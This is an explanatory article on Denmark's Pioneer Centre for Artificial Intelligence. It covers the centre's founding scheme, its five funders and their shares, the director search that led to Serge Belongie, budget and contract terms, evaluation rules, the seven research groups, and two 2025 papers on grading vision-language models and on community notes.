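# The Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Copenhagen: founding, funders and research agenda

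## What the centre is and how it was created

The Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence, or P1, is a Danish centre for basic research in artificial intelligence (AI). The University of Copenhagen hosts the centre and runs it with Aalborg University, Aarhus University, the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and the IT University of Copenhagen. Its director is Serge Belongie, an American computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with images. Five foundations fund the centre with about DKK 352 million (€47 million) for 2021 to 2034. It is called P1 because it was the first "pioneer centre", a type of research centre that Denmark introduced in 2018 and 2019 to attract world-leading scientists to the country. By 2025 there were four pioneer centres, according to the Danish National Research Foundation's *DNRF Self-assessment* (2025).

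### The five funders

One of the five funders, the Danish National Research Foundation (DNRF), is public. Parliament set it up in 1991, with DKK 2 billion from the state, to finance outstanding basic research. Under its governing act, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om Danmarks Grundforskningsfond* (Retsinformation), the minister for higher education and science appoints the board and supervises the foundation, and the auditor general audits its accounts.

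The other four are private foundations, and each is linked to a company. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J.C. Jacobsen founded in 1876, controls the Carlsberg brewing group. The Lundbeck Foundation is the majority owner of the drug company Lundbeck. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs. The Villum Foundation gets its money from the group that makes Velux roof windows.

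The Pioneer Centre for AI's web page *The Centre* lists all five funders as private foundations, but the DNRF is public. Its capital came from the state, which added DKK 3 billion in 2008 and another DKK 3 billion in 2014. The DNRF resembles a private foundation because it decides on its own grants and funds them from its own capital, whereas Denmark's other public research funders depend on yearly appropriations.

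### Origin of the scheme, 2018–2019

The idea goes back to a government research strategy of December 2017, in which ministers said they wanted Danish researchers and universities to be among the best in the world. In its draft budget for 2019, the government proposed DKK 206.9 million for a new kind of elite centre. On 2 November 2018, the government and six other parties signed an agreement that allocated DKK 180 million of the coming year's research money to pioneer centres (*Fordeling af forskningsreserven*, 2018). The parties reserved 1.5% of the funds for administration, which would explain why the ministry later gave the sum as DKK 177.4 million.

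Five days later the minister, Tommy Ahlers, put a bill before parliament, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Danmarks Grundforskningsfond* (2018). Until then the DNRF had mainly funded Centers of Excellence, research groups that typically receive DKK 80–100 million over at most ten years. The bill allowed the foundation to finance research units "with particular focus on transformative research" as well, either alone or together with private foundations. Ahlers defined transformative research as basic research that aims at fundamental scientific breaks and can change how a field sees a given matter. Parliament passed the bill as law no. 1570 of 18 December 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019.

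The universities had backed the plan when the ministry consulted them that summer, but they had concerns. Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet's *Kommenteret høringsnotat over høringssvar til udkast til forslag til lov om ændring* (2018), the ministry's summary of the replies, records a fear that the new centres would come at the expense of the Centers of Excellence. The ministry responded by raising the amount the DNRF may award each year from about DKK 460 million to DKK 470 million. The University of Copenhagen, which later hosted the first centre, also worried that funding aimed at the very top would take money away from fields that seldom reach that level, but the ministry offered no particular remedy for this.

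The Danish National Research Foundation's *Agreement on Pioneer Centers initiative is in place* (2019) announced on 3 May 2019 that the five funders had created a pool of DKK 1 billion. The public share was DKK 400 million, with 177 million from Parliament and 223 million from the DNRF. The four private foundations, which had never before joined the DNRF in a national research programme, promised the remaining 600 million. Three weeks later, the Danish Agency for Science and Higher Education's *Implementation Model for Pioneer Centres* (2019) provided for two or three centres, each with DKK 200–500 million and normally a life of 13 years. Even the smallest would have at least twice the budget of a typical Center of Excellence.

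### Why AI, and which models

The 2018 political agreement did not set a subject for the pioneer centres. The foundations had to choose one to three broad themes that, alone or together, left room for every discipline, and they picked AI and climate/energy. Jens Kehlet Nørskov, then chair of the DNRF, argued that AI would shape society in many ways and that Denmark should help develop it and ensure it was ethically sound.

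The foundations make a longer case on the Danish National Research Foundation's *What is a Pioneer Center* page. They expect AI to change health care, industry and the job market, name alienation and the loss of privacy among the dangers, and conclude that the full benefit depends on research in all fields. Their examples of relevant work include the theory of algorithms, robotics, climate prediction, democratic institutions and the future of work. This argument relies on the breadth of AI's effects, so it would also have supported choosing several other general-purpose technologies, and it does not show that Denmark was especially well placed to do AI research. A broad theme probably also made the centre easier to fund, because each foundation could finance only what its charter allowed. Including medicine, energy and social science gave all four foundations a reason to join in funding the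 AI centre, and all four did.

The agency cited three older institutions as models for the centres: Bell Labs, the American telephone company's laboratory, whose staff invented the transistor; the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, whose scientists have won many Nobel Prizes; and the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, where Bohr gathered many of the founders of quantum mechanics. The agency concluded that breakthroughs come from matching a first-rate director with a promising field and then providing time, money and freedom. The evidence for this is thin, because three famous successes don't show how often the same approach has failed, and Bell Labs had the support of a telephone monopoly, which is much stronger backing than a 13-year grant.

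### The search for a director

If the director matters most, the search for one matters more than the call for projects. The agency laid it out in 13 stages.

| Stages | Who acts | What they do | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The foundations | Choose the themes | – |
| 2–3 | Independent Research Fund Denmark, then the universities | The fund suggests up to ten names; each university nominates up to five | Up to 40 |
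| 4 | International panel | Draws up a shortlist | Up to 10 |
| 5–6 | The foundations | Pick those they can finance together and hold introductory meetings | 2–3 |
| 7–10 | Candidates, panel, foundations | Candidates write a first project description and budget; the panel assesses it; the foundations interview | 2–3 |
| 11–13 | Foundations, candidates, universities | Preliminary offer, full project description, contract | 2–3 |

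The Independent Research Fund, a state body that finances researchers' own ideas, provided names only as inspiration, and the universities could ignore them. The panel was to have a chair and six members, all at least as distinguished as the people they judged. The foundations nominated its members and the minister appointed them, but the minister could not propose candidates for director.

The agency divided the roles this way to keep whoever nominated a candidate out of the final decision. The separation is strong in the early stages but weaker later, because a university that nominated someone may become the prospective host, which attends the interview and signs the contract. The foundations choose the experts who advise them. They alone decide on the funding, however, and could reject an invited candidate after the interview or after the full project description, then move to the next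 name on a ranked list.

A university sends in a short statement on how its nominee meets the criteria, which include outstanding research, a record of ideas that changed a field, a willingness to keep risky projects going and experience of leading research abroad. There is no project to judge during the first six stages. Only the two or three people who get through the introductory meetings write a plan, together with the Danish university that would host them. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2022), the Danish National Research Foundation calls this direct recruitment and traces it to American universities, reasoning that the best research leaders do not answer job advertisements and have to be asked.

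Aarhus University objected to direct recruitment in 2018 and wanted the grants awarded in open and free competition, as they are for Centers of Excellence. The ministry replied that the DNRF's act requires open competition only "normally", and that a search of the market might be the best way to reach researchers of this rank. A scientist with a chair and a laboratory in the United States has little reason to enter a Danish contest, but an open call lets a board compare rival plans for the same money. The DNRF's 2021 round for Centers of Excellence drew 149 outline proposals, 25 of which went on to full applications. Direct recruitment leaves the funders with at most three plans, all from people they already want to hire.

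Little is publicly known about how the search for the AI director went in practice. In the Danish National Research Foundation's *Five research foundations join forces* (2021), the funders reported that they were opening contract negotiations with Belongie after "a thorough application process", but did not name any other candidates or panel members, or say how many people had reached each stage. The numbers in the table are therefore the planned limits, and the actual field may have been smaller.

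Belongie was an honorary professor at DTU when the idea arose for a joint effort by five Danish universities with strong computer vision groups. He recalled in the University of Copenhagen's *How bird’s species made new Professor Serge Belongie world-famous within Computer Vision* that he liked the idea but did not realise it would include a role for him. In *The Difference Is*, an interview on the website of the investment firm LDV Capital, he starts the story with visits to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international species database with its headquarters in Copenhagen. Through those visits he learned of the AI research taking shape in Denmark, came for a summer and eventually stayed. It helped that his wife is Danish and that Europe had ELLIS, a network of machine-learning laboratories. He recalls in ELLIS's *Something remarkable is taking shape in the European Machine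 Learning community* that when a former colleague warned him he would "fall off the face of the earth" in Europe, his first thought was that the colleague had not heard of ELLIS.

These recollections suggest that Danish researchers knew Belongie well before any panel considered him, and that his candidacy and the plans for the centre developed together. DTU Compute, DTU's department for mathematics and computer science, mentions a working group that formulated the centre's research plans, with Professor Lars Kai Hansen as DTU's member. This was within the rules, under which candidates were to plan with the universities, but it means that "person first" describes the formal procedure better than the actual events. The funders later adjusted the search, the peer review and the assessment criteria for the second round of pioneer centres.

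### Belongie before Copenhagen

Belongie studied electrical engineering at Caltech and received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2000 under Jitendra Malik, a leading figure in computer vision. With Malik he proposed shape context, a method by which a computer recognises an object from its outline. The program samples points along the outline. Around each point it lays a grid of rings and wedges, like a dartboard, and counts how many of the other points fall into each cell. The rings widen with distance from the point, so the grid captures nearby parts of the outline in more detail. These counts describe where the point sits within the whole shape. To compare two shapes, such as two handwritten sevens, the program pairs the points with the most similar counts, bends one outline towards the other and measures the remaining difference. The method became a standard tool for object recognition in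 the years before deep learning.

Belongie was a professor at the University of California, San Diego, from 2001 to 2013. He then moved to Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus, where he also became associate dean. While he was in San Diego, a casual conversation raised the question of whether a computer could name any bird from a photograph. This grew into Visipedia, a project with Pietro Perona of Caltech that combines image recognition with the knowledge of enthusiasts. Belongie has said that the work humbled the computer scientists, who soon found that they needed people who knew about birds. He has also said that he wants young researchers at the centre to work with outside experts in the same way.

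Belongie has also co-founded three companies. Digital Persona made fingerprint readers for the mass market and was later bought by Crossmatch. Anchovi Labs, which grew out of the bird work, made software for sorting personal photographs and was bought by Dropbox. Orpix develops image recognition. This record suits a centre whose funders want basic research to be useful to society, though Belongie told LDV Capital that all three companies date from before the rise of deep learning and that little of their methodology is useful today.

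### Dates and building

The centre was founded in 2021, but accounts of its beginning differ by up to nine months, mostly because they count from different events. The funders announced the negotiations on 7 April 2021, and Belongie moved to Denmark that summer. On 18 October, *Agreement ready for Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the Danish National Research Foundation (DNRF), reported that all five foundations and all five universities had approved the agreement. The DNRF nevertheless dates the centre from 1 July 2021. This is most likely when the grant period begins, since 13 years from that date would end in 2034, the final year the DNRF gives. DTU Compute puts the start in the autumn of 2021. The official opening took place on 28 March 2022 in the Black Diamond, the Royal Library's building on the Copenhagen waterfront.

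The centre moved into its permanent home, the University of Copenhagen's old astronomical observatory in the city's Botanical Garden, in February 2023. In *Leading American researcher and DKK 350 million will take Danish artificial intelligence* (2021), the university hoped to have the centre there by the end of that year, but the building needed renovation first. The staff spent 2021 and 2022 in temporary rooms in the Østerbro district. The Observatory has 60 workspaces, along with meeting and seminar rooms, for researchers from all five universities and their guests.

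## How the DKK 352 million is supplied, spent and reviewed

The centre's 13-year grant is DKK 352.4 million, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Pioneer Centre for AI* page. The public funder, the DNRF, pays the largest share.

| Funder | DKK million | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| DNRF | 144.0 | 40.9% |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 54.0 | 15.3% |
| Villum Foundation | 47.5 | 13.5% |
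| Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations together | about 107 | 30.3% |

The Danish National Research Foundation reports its share in its 2021 annual report, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation reports DKK 54 million on its website. Villum Fonden's *Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence* lists the exact Villum figure as DKK 47,466,667. The figure in the last row is calculated by subtraction, not published. An even split would put the Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations at about DKK 53 million each, close to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's share, but the two may have paid quite different amounts. Another Novo Nordisk Foundation web page, *Pioneer Centre for AI*, lists a grant of DKK 350 million, but this is the rounded total for the whole centre, more than six times what the foundation gave.

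The DNRF's share averages about DKK 11 million a year over 13 years, close to the DKK 10 million a year it gives an average Center of Excellence. The AI centre is much bigger than an ordinary centre because private foundations supply the other DKK 208 million.

### The full-cost budget

Danish state funds normally cover a research project's direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, and add 44% of that amount for shared costs, such as buildings. A project with direct costs of DKK 10 million therefore receives DKK 14.4 million, regardless of its actual shared costs. The DNRF's charter requires it to use the same rate.

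The pioneer centres instead use a full-cost budget, which itemises every cost and which all the funders must approve. In November 2019, Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet (2019), the ministry for higher education and science, asked parliament's Finance Committee to exempt the DNRF's pioneer centre grants from the 44% rate. Without the exemption, the DNRF would have paid for shared costs twice, once in the itemised budget and once through the percentage. The ministry added that the DNRF's payments for indirect costs would still be capped at 44% of direct costs, so the change would not cost the foundation more. The request did not affect Centers of Excellence, and the parties agreed that the model would set no precedent for other research funding.

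The host university draws up the budget together with the director. They first sort the expected costs into nine types, which appear in Styrelsen for Forskning og Uddannelse's *Omkostningstyper vedr. pionercentre* (2019), a set of annexes to the implementation model that the Danish Agency for Science and Higher Education issued under its Danish name:

1. pay for academic staff
2. pay for technical and administrative staff
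3. instruments, equipment and access to data
4. running costs, such as materials, IT and travel
5. project administration
6. staff administration, such as recruitment and payroll
7. rent, furniture and cleaning
8. water, heating, electricity and waste
9. management by the rector, dean and head of department

For types 5 to 8, the budget includes only marginal costs, the extra expenses the centre causes. It leaves out the salaries of people the university already employs and the equipment it already owns, which the university contributes without charge. If researchers on the centre's payroll teach the university's students, the university credits the centre for the work.

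The next step is to divide the costs. The Danish Agency for Science and Higher Education provided a model split, which the parties could adjust to each centre:

| Cost types | DNRF | Private foundations | Universities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 28% | 52% | – | 80% |
| 6–8 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 9 | – | – | 2% | 2% |
| All | 38% | 54% | 8% | 100% |

In this model, the private foundations pay about two-thirds of the cost of the research itself (types 1–5) and a ninth of the cost of premises and staff administration (types 6–8), with public money covering most of the latter. Across the whole pioneer centre scheme, the agency allowed the private foundations to spend at most 5% of their DKK 600 million on types 6–8, and the DNRF up to DKK 123 million (31%) of its DKK 400 million.

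The AI centre's grant matches the model's split between the DNRF and the private foundations, with the DNRF paying 41% and the foundations 59% when the universities' share is left out. The universities' contribution is additional to the DKK 352 million. It would be about DKK 31 million at the model's 8%, or about DKK 39 million at the maximum of 10%. These estimates exclude the cost of professors whom the universities already employed, so the centre's full cost is higher.

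According to the Pioneer Centre for AI, each of the five universities received part of the grant to hire PhD students and postdocs and to help recruit new faculty. The grant also has to support a secretariat in Copenhagen, whose work includes finance, communications and fundraising. Under the standard contract, the four universities other than the host employ their own researchers, and the host university transfers the money for their salaries.

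### The standard contract

The 2019 annexes include a standard contract for pioneer centres. It is a template with blanks for names and sums, so the agreement that the five funders and five universities approved in October 2021 may differ from it on any of the points below.

Under the template, the director is a full-time employee of the host university and spends at least 80% of their working time on the centre. The director decides how to spend the money and is responsible for keeping to the budget. The university needs the director's consent to hire a professor, associate professor or tenure-track assistant professor for the centre. The director must also declare any outside work or business interests that could affect the job. This rule has some relevance to Belongie, who has co-founded three companies.

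The university promises not to cut staff in ways that would harm the research plan. If it provides less co-funding than it agreed to, the funders may reduce the grant in proportion. The university owns the equipment that the centre buys, and any money left over at the end goes back to the funders.

The grant does not rise with prices and wages. With inflation at 2% a year, a fixed annual payment would buy 16% less in the tenth year than in the first. Salaries are probably the centre's largest expense, so it would have to employ slightly fewer people each year or find money elsewhere. The template allows the centre to accept grants from research councils, other foundations and companies if the university agrees.

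The agency wrote in the implementation model that nobody could close a pioneer centre for poor progress before an evaluation in year 10. Under the template, however, the funders or the university may end the agreement at three months' notice if renegotiation fails after the director leaves, or after the funders judge that the director is doing the job badly or that the centre is missing important parts of its research plan. They may also do so if one party breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within 30 days. The contract takes precedence over its appendices, which include the implementation model. A pioneer centre therefore has a weaker claim to ten years of money than the agency's description suggests, and its future depends heavily on the director staying.

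### Reporting and evaluation

The director sends the funders accounts and a scientific report by 31 March each year. The current rules are in the DNRF's *Retningslinjer for budget og regnskab samt den faglige årsrapportering* (2025). The main text of the scientific report should not exceed eight pages, and it must include a short judgement of whether the year's progress was satisfactory.

The DNRF pays out the grant on behalf of all five funders. It transfers half of the year's budget once it has approved the previous year's accounts, and the rest after the centre updates its figures in November. The director can move money between budget items and between years, but must explain any change of more than 7% in an item and get the DNRF's approval. A finance officer at the host university signs a statement that actual spending on cost types 6–8 is at least as high as the percentage in the contract.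 Without this check, a university could treat its share for premises and administration as a flat overhead charge, which the full-cost budget was meant to replace.

Board members and chief executives from the foundations also meet the centre's staff once a year, for two and a half hours. The director goes through the year's work, and younger researchers typically present one or two projects, preferably including some of the riskier ones. The funders pick a special topic for each meeting.

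In years 4 and 8, a scientific advisory board of three leading researchers spends a working day at the centre. Its members talk to PhD students, postdocs, group leaders and the university's management, then write a report with any recommendations. Counting from 1 July 2021, year 4 ended in June 2025 and year 8 will end in June 2029. The funders may publish the reports but do not have to. They appoint the board from the director's suggestions, so its visits are better suited to giving advice than to deciding whether the centre deserves its funding.

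The stop/go evaluation in year 10, from July 2030 to June 2031, is more independent. Three researchers who have not served on the advisory board visit the centre and write a report. The Independent Research Fund, the host university and the funders can suggest candidates, and the funders choose among them. The centre supplies a self-evaluation and a new research plan. The funders would then decide in the first half of 2031.

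If the centre is not extended, it winds down over three years and closes in 2034. An extension normally adds five years before the three-year phase-out, which would move the closure to 2039. The DKK 352 million covers only the first 13 years, so an extension would presumably need new money.

The 2025 rules also mention a first period of six years and a second of four, and require the DNRF's permission to carry money from one to the other. The 2019 model has no break after year 6, so this wording is probably left over from the rules for the Centers of Excellence, which run for six to ten years.

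### The budget for one year

Dividing the grant by 13 gives DKK 27.1 million a year, the average that the DNRF uses. The centre can spend more than this in a normal year because the last three years are a phase-out with smaller payments. Under the 2019 annexes, these are 25–50% of a normal year's grant in the first year of the phase-out, 25% in the second and 0–25% in the third. Together, the three payments add up to between half and all of one normal year. The whole grant is therefore worth 10.5 to 11 normal years:

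- 352.4 ÷ 11 = DKK 32.0 million a year
- 352.4 ÷ 10.5 = DKK 33.6 million a year

This is an illustration, not the centre's budget. Actual spending will probably be less even, since a new centre needs time to hire people. The template contract treats similar percentages as cuts from the normal grant, while the phase-out annex treats them as the amounts to pay. Under the contract's reading, the phase-out payments are larger and a normal year is worth only about DKK 30–33 million.

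The grant is large for Denmark, but it supports many fairly small teams at five universities. An even split of DKK 32–34 million a year among the centre's seven research groups would give each less than DKK 5 million, about half of what an average Center of Excellence receives.

The AI centre's DKK 352 million is near the middle of the DKK 200–500 million range that the agency planned for each pioneer centre, and is just over a third of the original DKK 1 billion pool. A later pioneer centre, for Power-to-X (the use of electricity to make fuels and chemicals), received DKK 300 million in 2022. The Lundbeck Foundation's *Grants & Prizes* puts the foundation's contribution to that centre at DKK 43 million, or 14%. The same proportion of the AI grant would be about DKK 50 million, which makes a roughly even split with the Carlsberg Foundation more plausible but does not prove it.

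### How far the private foundations can steer the centre

Private foundations pay for 59% of the grant, which raises the worry that they can steer what public universities study. They had the most influence before the research began, when they chose AI as a theme together with the DNRF and selected candidates for director partly by whether the research fitted their own charters and strategies.

Public money followed these choices. For every krone from the private foundations, the DNRF added about 0.69 kroner, and the universities added staff time and equipment. The DNRF had to take part in every grant, but each of the agency's examples of how to fund a centre also included at least one private foundation. A field that interested no private foundation would have had little chance of a pioneer centre, however good its researchers were.

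The funders have less say once a centre is running. Under the template, the director controls the spending within the research plan. The funders take no share in inventions or other intellectual property, and the centre has to publish its results without undue delay. The director may not accept obligations that would make publication harder. Novo Nordisk and Lundbeck could gain from better AI for drug research, but so could their competitors, who can read the same papers. The DNRF, which is the largest funder, also handles the administration for all five, so the centre doesn't have to negotiate its budget with each private foundation separately.

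The protection of research freedom is weaker. The director, the university and the funders all agree to pay attention to it, but the clause doesn't define it or set a penalty of its own. A university that thought a foundation was interfering could ask for an explanation, try to renegotiate, and finally give notice or go to court in Copenhagen. If it gave notice, the funders would only have to pay for the PhD students to finish, so this would cost the university far more than it would cost the foundations.

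The year-10 review also puts a subtler pressure on the director, which no intellectual property clause can remove. The funders appoint the review panel and make the final decision themselves, whereas the minister had a role in appointing experts only for the director search panel. A director who hopes for five more years has good reason to keep the funders interested, and may choose projects with that in mind even if nobody asks.

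## What the seven research groups study and what they have found

Each of the centre's seven research groups, which it calls collaboratories, works on one family of AI methods. The founders also chose ten areas of social need, such as health, climate and crisis relief, and any group could work in any area. The University of Copenhagen announced in 2021 that leading researchers would spend five to seven years on each area, working with companies and public institutions. It expected this work to produce research, innovation and spin-out companies, but gave no targets for any area.

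### Belongie's reasons

One of Belongie's two main reasons for this agenda was Danish data. He said Denmark's public institutions collect data in a way you would never find in the United States, and that researchers could use it to predict the early stages of breast cancer, monitor endangered species or plan cities. In an interview with the University of Copenhagen, he added that Denmark protects personal data strictly but makes it fairly simple to work with anonymised records. His example was Mads Nielsen's computer analysis of breast cancer images, which he thought would be very difficult in the United States because nobody there has gathered the data in one place.

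The other reason was the need for explanations. In 2021, Belongie thought that the initial hype about large datasets and advanced algorithms was subsiding, and that people would have to understand how a system reaches its predictions before basing important decisions on them. He was wrong about the hype, since OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, but the need for explanations has grown because more people now rely on systems that nobody can fully explain.

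Belongie also said that the centre is a scientific project and "not a start-up incubator". He accepts that a spin-out company is sometimes the best way to benefit society, but wants every project's main goal to be scientific.

### Which of the ten areas show work

The table uses the University of Copenhagen's later names for the areas. The examples come mainly from the Pioneer Centre for AI's *News & Events* page and its list of current programmes, *Active P1 Programs*.

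| Area | Examples of work |
|---|---|
| Biotech, life and health sciences | Brain scans of stroke patients, side effects of medicines, the microbiome |
| Climate and conservation | Species recognition, water quality, marine and Arctic research |
| Education and capacity building | A programme on AI in education |
| Equality and inclusion | Studies of social and cultural bias in language models |
| Economic growth and entrepreneurship | A programme on machine learning, incentives and markets |
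| Crisis response | None listed |
| Information verification and validation | Studies of fact-checking |
| Energy and infrastructure | A study of urban highways, but nothing on energy |
| Security, ethics and justice | Programmes on data privacy and trustworthy AI |
| Public and social sector | Programmes on AI in society and participatory AI |

The Pioneer Centre for AI's work on health, climate and information verification has produced the most results. Counting its 17 two-year programmes could overstate how much research it does, because the centre offers each one at most DKK 50,000 to hold one or two workshops a year. Funding all 17 at that rate would cost DKK 850,000, or about 0.2% of the centre's grant. Researchers in a programme meet about a subject, but this may not lead to a research project.

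The programme on climate and conservation, one of the more developed, has members from several Danish universities and the company EIVA. Most earlier research in the field relied on images, and the Pioneer Centre for AI's *AI for Climate & Conservation* page describes plans to add sound recordings from nature, written descriptions and DNA.

Two of the health projects come closest to the original plan of working with companies and public bodies. In one, the University of Copenhagen's computer science department works with the company Cerebriu and Danish hospitals on reading the MRI scans of stroke patients. In the other, the department works with the Danish Medicines Agency and a Copenhagen hospital to detect side effects sooner. Innovation Fund Denmark helps pay for the stroke project. The centre reports both projects as news, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to either.

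### The seven collaboratories

The Pioneer Centre for AI lists 16 co-leads, seven of them based mainly at the University of Copenhagen.

| Collaboratory | Co-leads | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Causality and explainability | Sebastian Weichwald (Copenhagen), Aasa Feragen (DTU), Ira Assent (Aarhus) | Why a model gives the answer it does, and what would happen if conditions changed |
| Extended reality | Kasper Hornbæk (Copenhagen), Dan Witzner Hansen (IT University), Hans Gellersen (Aarhus) | How people use virtual and augmented reality |
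| Fine-grained analysis | Mads Nielsen (Copenhagen), Thomas Moeslund (Aalborg) | How to tell very similar things apart, such as two species of sparrow |
| Learning theory and optimisation | Christian Igel and Ole Winther (Copenhagen) | Why learning methods work and how to train models efficiently |
| Signals and decoding | Lars Kai Hansen (DTU), Zheng-Hua Tan (Aalborg) | How to extract information from signals such as sound |
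| Speech and language | Isabelle Augenstein (Copenhagen), Christian Hardmeier (IT University) | How computers can process the meaning of language |
| Networks and graphs | Roberta Sinatra (Copenhagen and IT University), Sune Lehmann Jørgensen (DTU) | How to model connected systems, such as friendships or the brain |

According to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Fundamental research, societal impact*, all seven groups share four aims: explainability, fairness, self-supervised learning and novelty detection. In self-supervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting a missing word. Novelty detection means recognising an input that differs from everything in the training data, so that the system can flag it instead of guessing.

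The causality group works on a common problem in which a model trained at one hospital does badly at another with different scanners and patients. Ordinary machine learning finds patterns that held in the training data, while a causal model also describes which factors produce which effects, so it can help predict what happens when a factor changes. The group also asks how a model can treat people fairly when its training data will never include every kind of case, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Causality and eXplainability* page. Weichwald, who took over from Jonas Peters as co-lead in 2023, told the University of Copenhagen (2023) that models used for critical decisions need guarantees about how they will behave in new environments, and even when users act maliciously.

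The networks group studies the traces that people leave when they travel, phone or post online. It wants to predict how people would respond to interventions, such as a change in how they can move around. According to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Networks and Graphs* page, one of the group's aims is to monitor behaviour on a national scale with guarantees of privacy and certified fairness for minorities. Denmark's data makes this more feasible than in most countries. It also makes the guarantees more important, because a system that follows a whole population would be dangerous if they failed.

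The speech and language group works on languages with little written material, on smaller models and on the spread of misinformation, according to the centre's *Speech and Language* page. The Villum Foundation has given Hornbæk, of the extended reality group, almost DKK 30 million to develop theories that predict whether people will find a computer system usable. This grant is separate from the centre's own, and its total is slightly more than the centre's grant provides in an average year.

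Belongie also brought his laboratory from Cornell Tech. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Belongie Lab* page describes work on fine-grained recognition, models that generate 2D and 3D images, methods for working out where a photograph was taken, and aids for people with impaired vision. Belongie names biodiversity and the spread of misinformation on social media as the lab's main applications.

The centre counts 624 publications on its website. Two from 2025, both of which acknowledge its grant, show how the research is done.

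### Grading an answer that is right but vague

*Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score models that take an image and a question and reply in free text. It gives partial credit for answers that are correct but less specific than the expected one. For a photograph of a Norway spruce, an ordinary test marks "a conifer" wrong, just as it would "a bicycle". Four of the seven authors, including Belongie, had funding from the centre.

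The method relies on a taxonomy, a tree of categories that runs from the most general to the most specific. Each category has a path from the top of the tree. The grader places the model's answer in the tree, counts the steps that its path shares with the path of the correct label, and calculates two scores:

- hierarchical precision = shared steps ÷ all steps in the answer's path
- hierarchical recall = shared steps ÷ all steps in the correct path

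Precision falls when an answer contains wrong information, and recall falls when it leaves out correct information. In one example, the picture shows a train and the answer is "a mode of transport". The answer's path has three steps, all correct, so precision is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. The correct path has four steps, so recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Both scores are necessary because a model that called every plant and animal "a living thing" would have perfect precision even though its answers would be useless.

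The researchers first tested whether existing measures of text similarity ranked pairs of categories in the same order as hierarchical precision. They drew 100,000 pairs from each of two taxonomies and measured agreement using a correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For species, exact word matching scored 0.01. The best measure used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and scored only 0.35.

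Placing free text in the tree was the harder problem. The researchers' program first looks for category names in the answer, starting with the ten that CLIP rates as most similar, and then for shared runs of two to four words. If several categories remain equally plausible, it looks for a broader category that includes them. The program chose exactly the right category for 47% of 416 answers that the researchers had placed by hand, compared with 17.5% for exact matching. Many of the misplaced answers landed close to the right category, as reflected in a combined precision and recall score of 0.80 out of 1.

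They then tested eight models on 6,000 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record plants and animals, and 6,000 pictures of other things, such as food, cars and landmarks. The new scores changed the ranking. On species, LLaVA, a small public model, came last under exact matching but did well on precision, because its vague answers were seldom wrong. GPT-4 led on most measures, but a version of the Chinese model Qwen beat it on precision because GPT-4 more often named a specific species and got it wrong. Changing the instructions could make GPT-4 both more specific and more accurate about species, while the other models that responded to the change gained on one score and lost on the other.

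The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest. The scoring method can still grade newer models. Its main weakness is the program that places the answers, which misses the exact category more than half the time, and these errors affect every model's score. The taxonomies also divide some groups of species more finely than others, so the same kind of mistake can be penalized more heavily in one part of the tree than in another.

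The scores measure how close two categories are in the tree, not how harmful it is to confuse them, which also limits their practical use. The deadly death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so a model that mistook one for the other would score well. A developer could correct for this by giving dangerous mistakes extra weight. The paper suggests that experts could weight the steps in the tree, but to reflect differences in meaning rather than danger.

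### Whether community notes can replace fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying professional fact-checkers in the United States and let users correct misleading posts instead. It was following X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write "community notes" that appear under a post only if users with differing viewpoints rate them as helpful. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) studied how much these volunteers rely on the professionals they are supposed to replace. Augenstein is one of the four authors, and the centre and two European Union grants funded the work.

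The researchers downloaded all 1.5 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, only 135,000 of which users had rated as helpful. They removed non-English notes, notes on posts that users did not consider misleading, and notes about advertising and scams, leaving 664,000. They sorted the links in these notes into 13 types, first with a list of fact-checking organisations and a search for words such as "fact-check" in the address, then by hand for the most common websites. They used GPT-4 to sort the rest.

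At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. An earlier study found 1.2%, but it used a shorter list of organisations and probably counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news. Much of the increase may therefore come from a broader and more sensible definition rather than greater reliance on fact-checkers.

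The authors expected volunteers to need professionals most when a post belonged to a larger story, such as a conspiracy theory, that nobody can refute in a few lines. They had GPT-4 classify 8,000 pairs of posts and notes, half of them with a fact-checking link, and checked its classifications against 100 pairs that two of the authors had labelled. Of the pairs with a link, 44% concerned a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, compared with 22% of those without.

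This supports their hypothesis, but the balanced sample makes notes on X look more reliant on fact-checkers than they are. If 7% of all helpful notes link to a fact-checker, these percentages imply that about 13% of those on broader narratives do, compared with 5% of the rest.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that good community notes depend on professional fact-checking. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that fact-checkers are a useful source for a minority of notes and matter more for notes about conspiracy theories. Links to fact-checks can understate the reliance, because a volunteer may read a fact-check but cite the original document. But careful volunteers may write better notes and also look for better sources, which would explain part of the difference between helpful and unhelpful notes. The data also cannot show what volunteers would do if the fact-checkers closed.

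Users disagreed about the fact-checkers too. In a sample of 20,000 notes, those with fact-checking links had higher ratings overall. Users praised the sources in these notes more often, but also complained more often that they were missing or unreliable. This disagreement matters because a note on X needs support from people who usually disagree.

### Other results

One of these studies relies on photographs and categories from international databases and the other on an American company's files, so neither uses the Danish public data that Belongie gave as a reason for the centre. Researchers elsewhere could have done both, although they were done in Copenhagen because of the centre's money and people. The hospital projects depend far more on Denmark.

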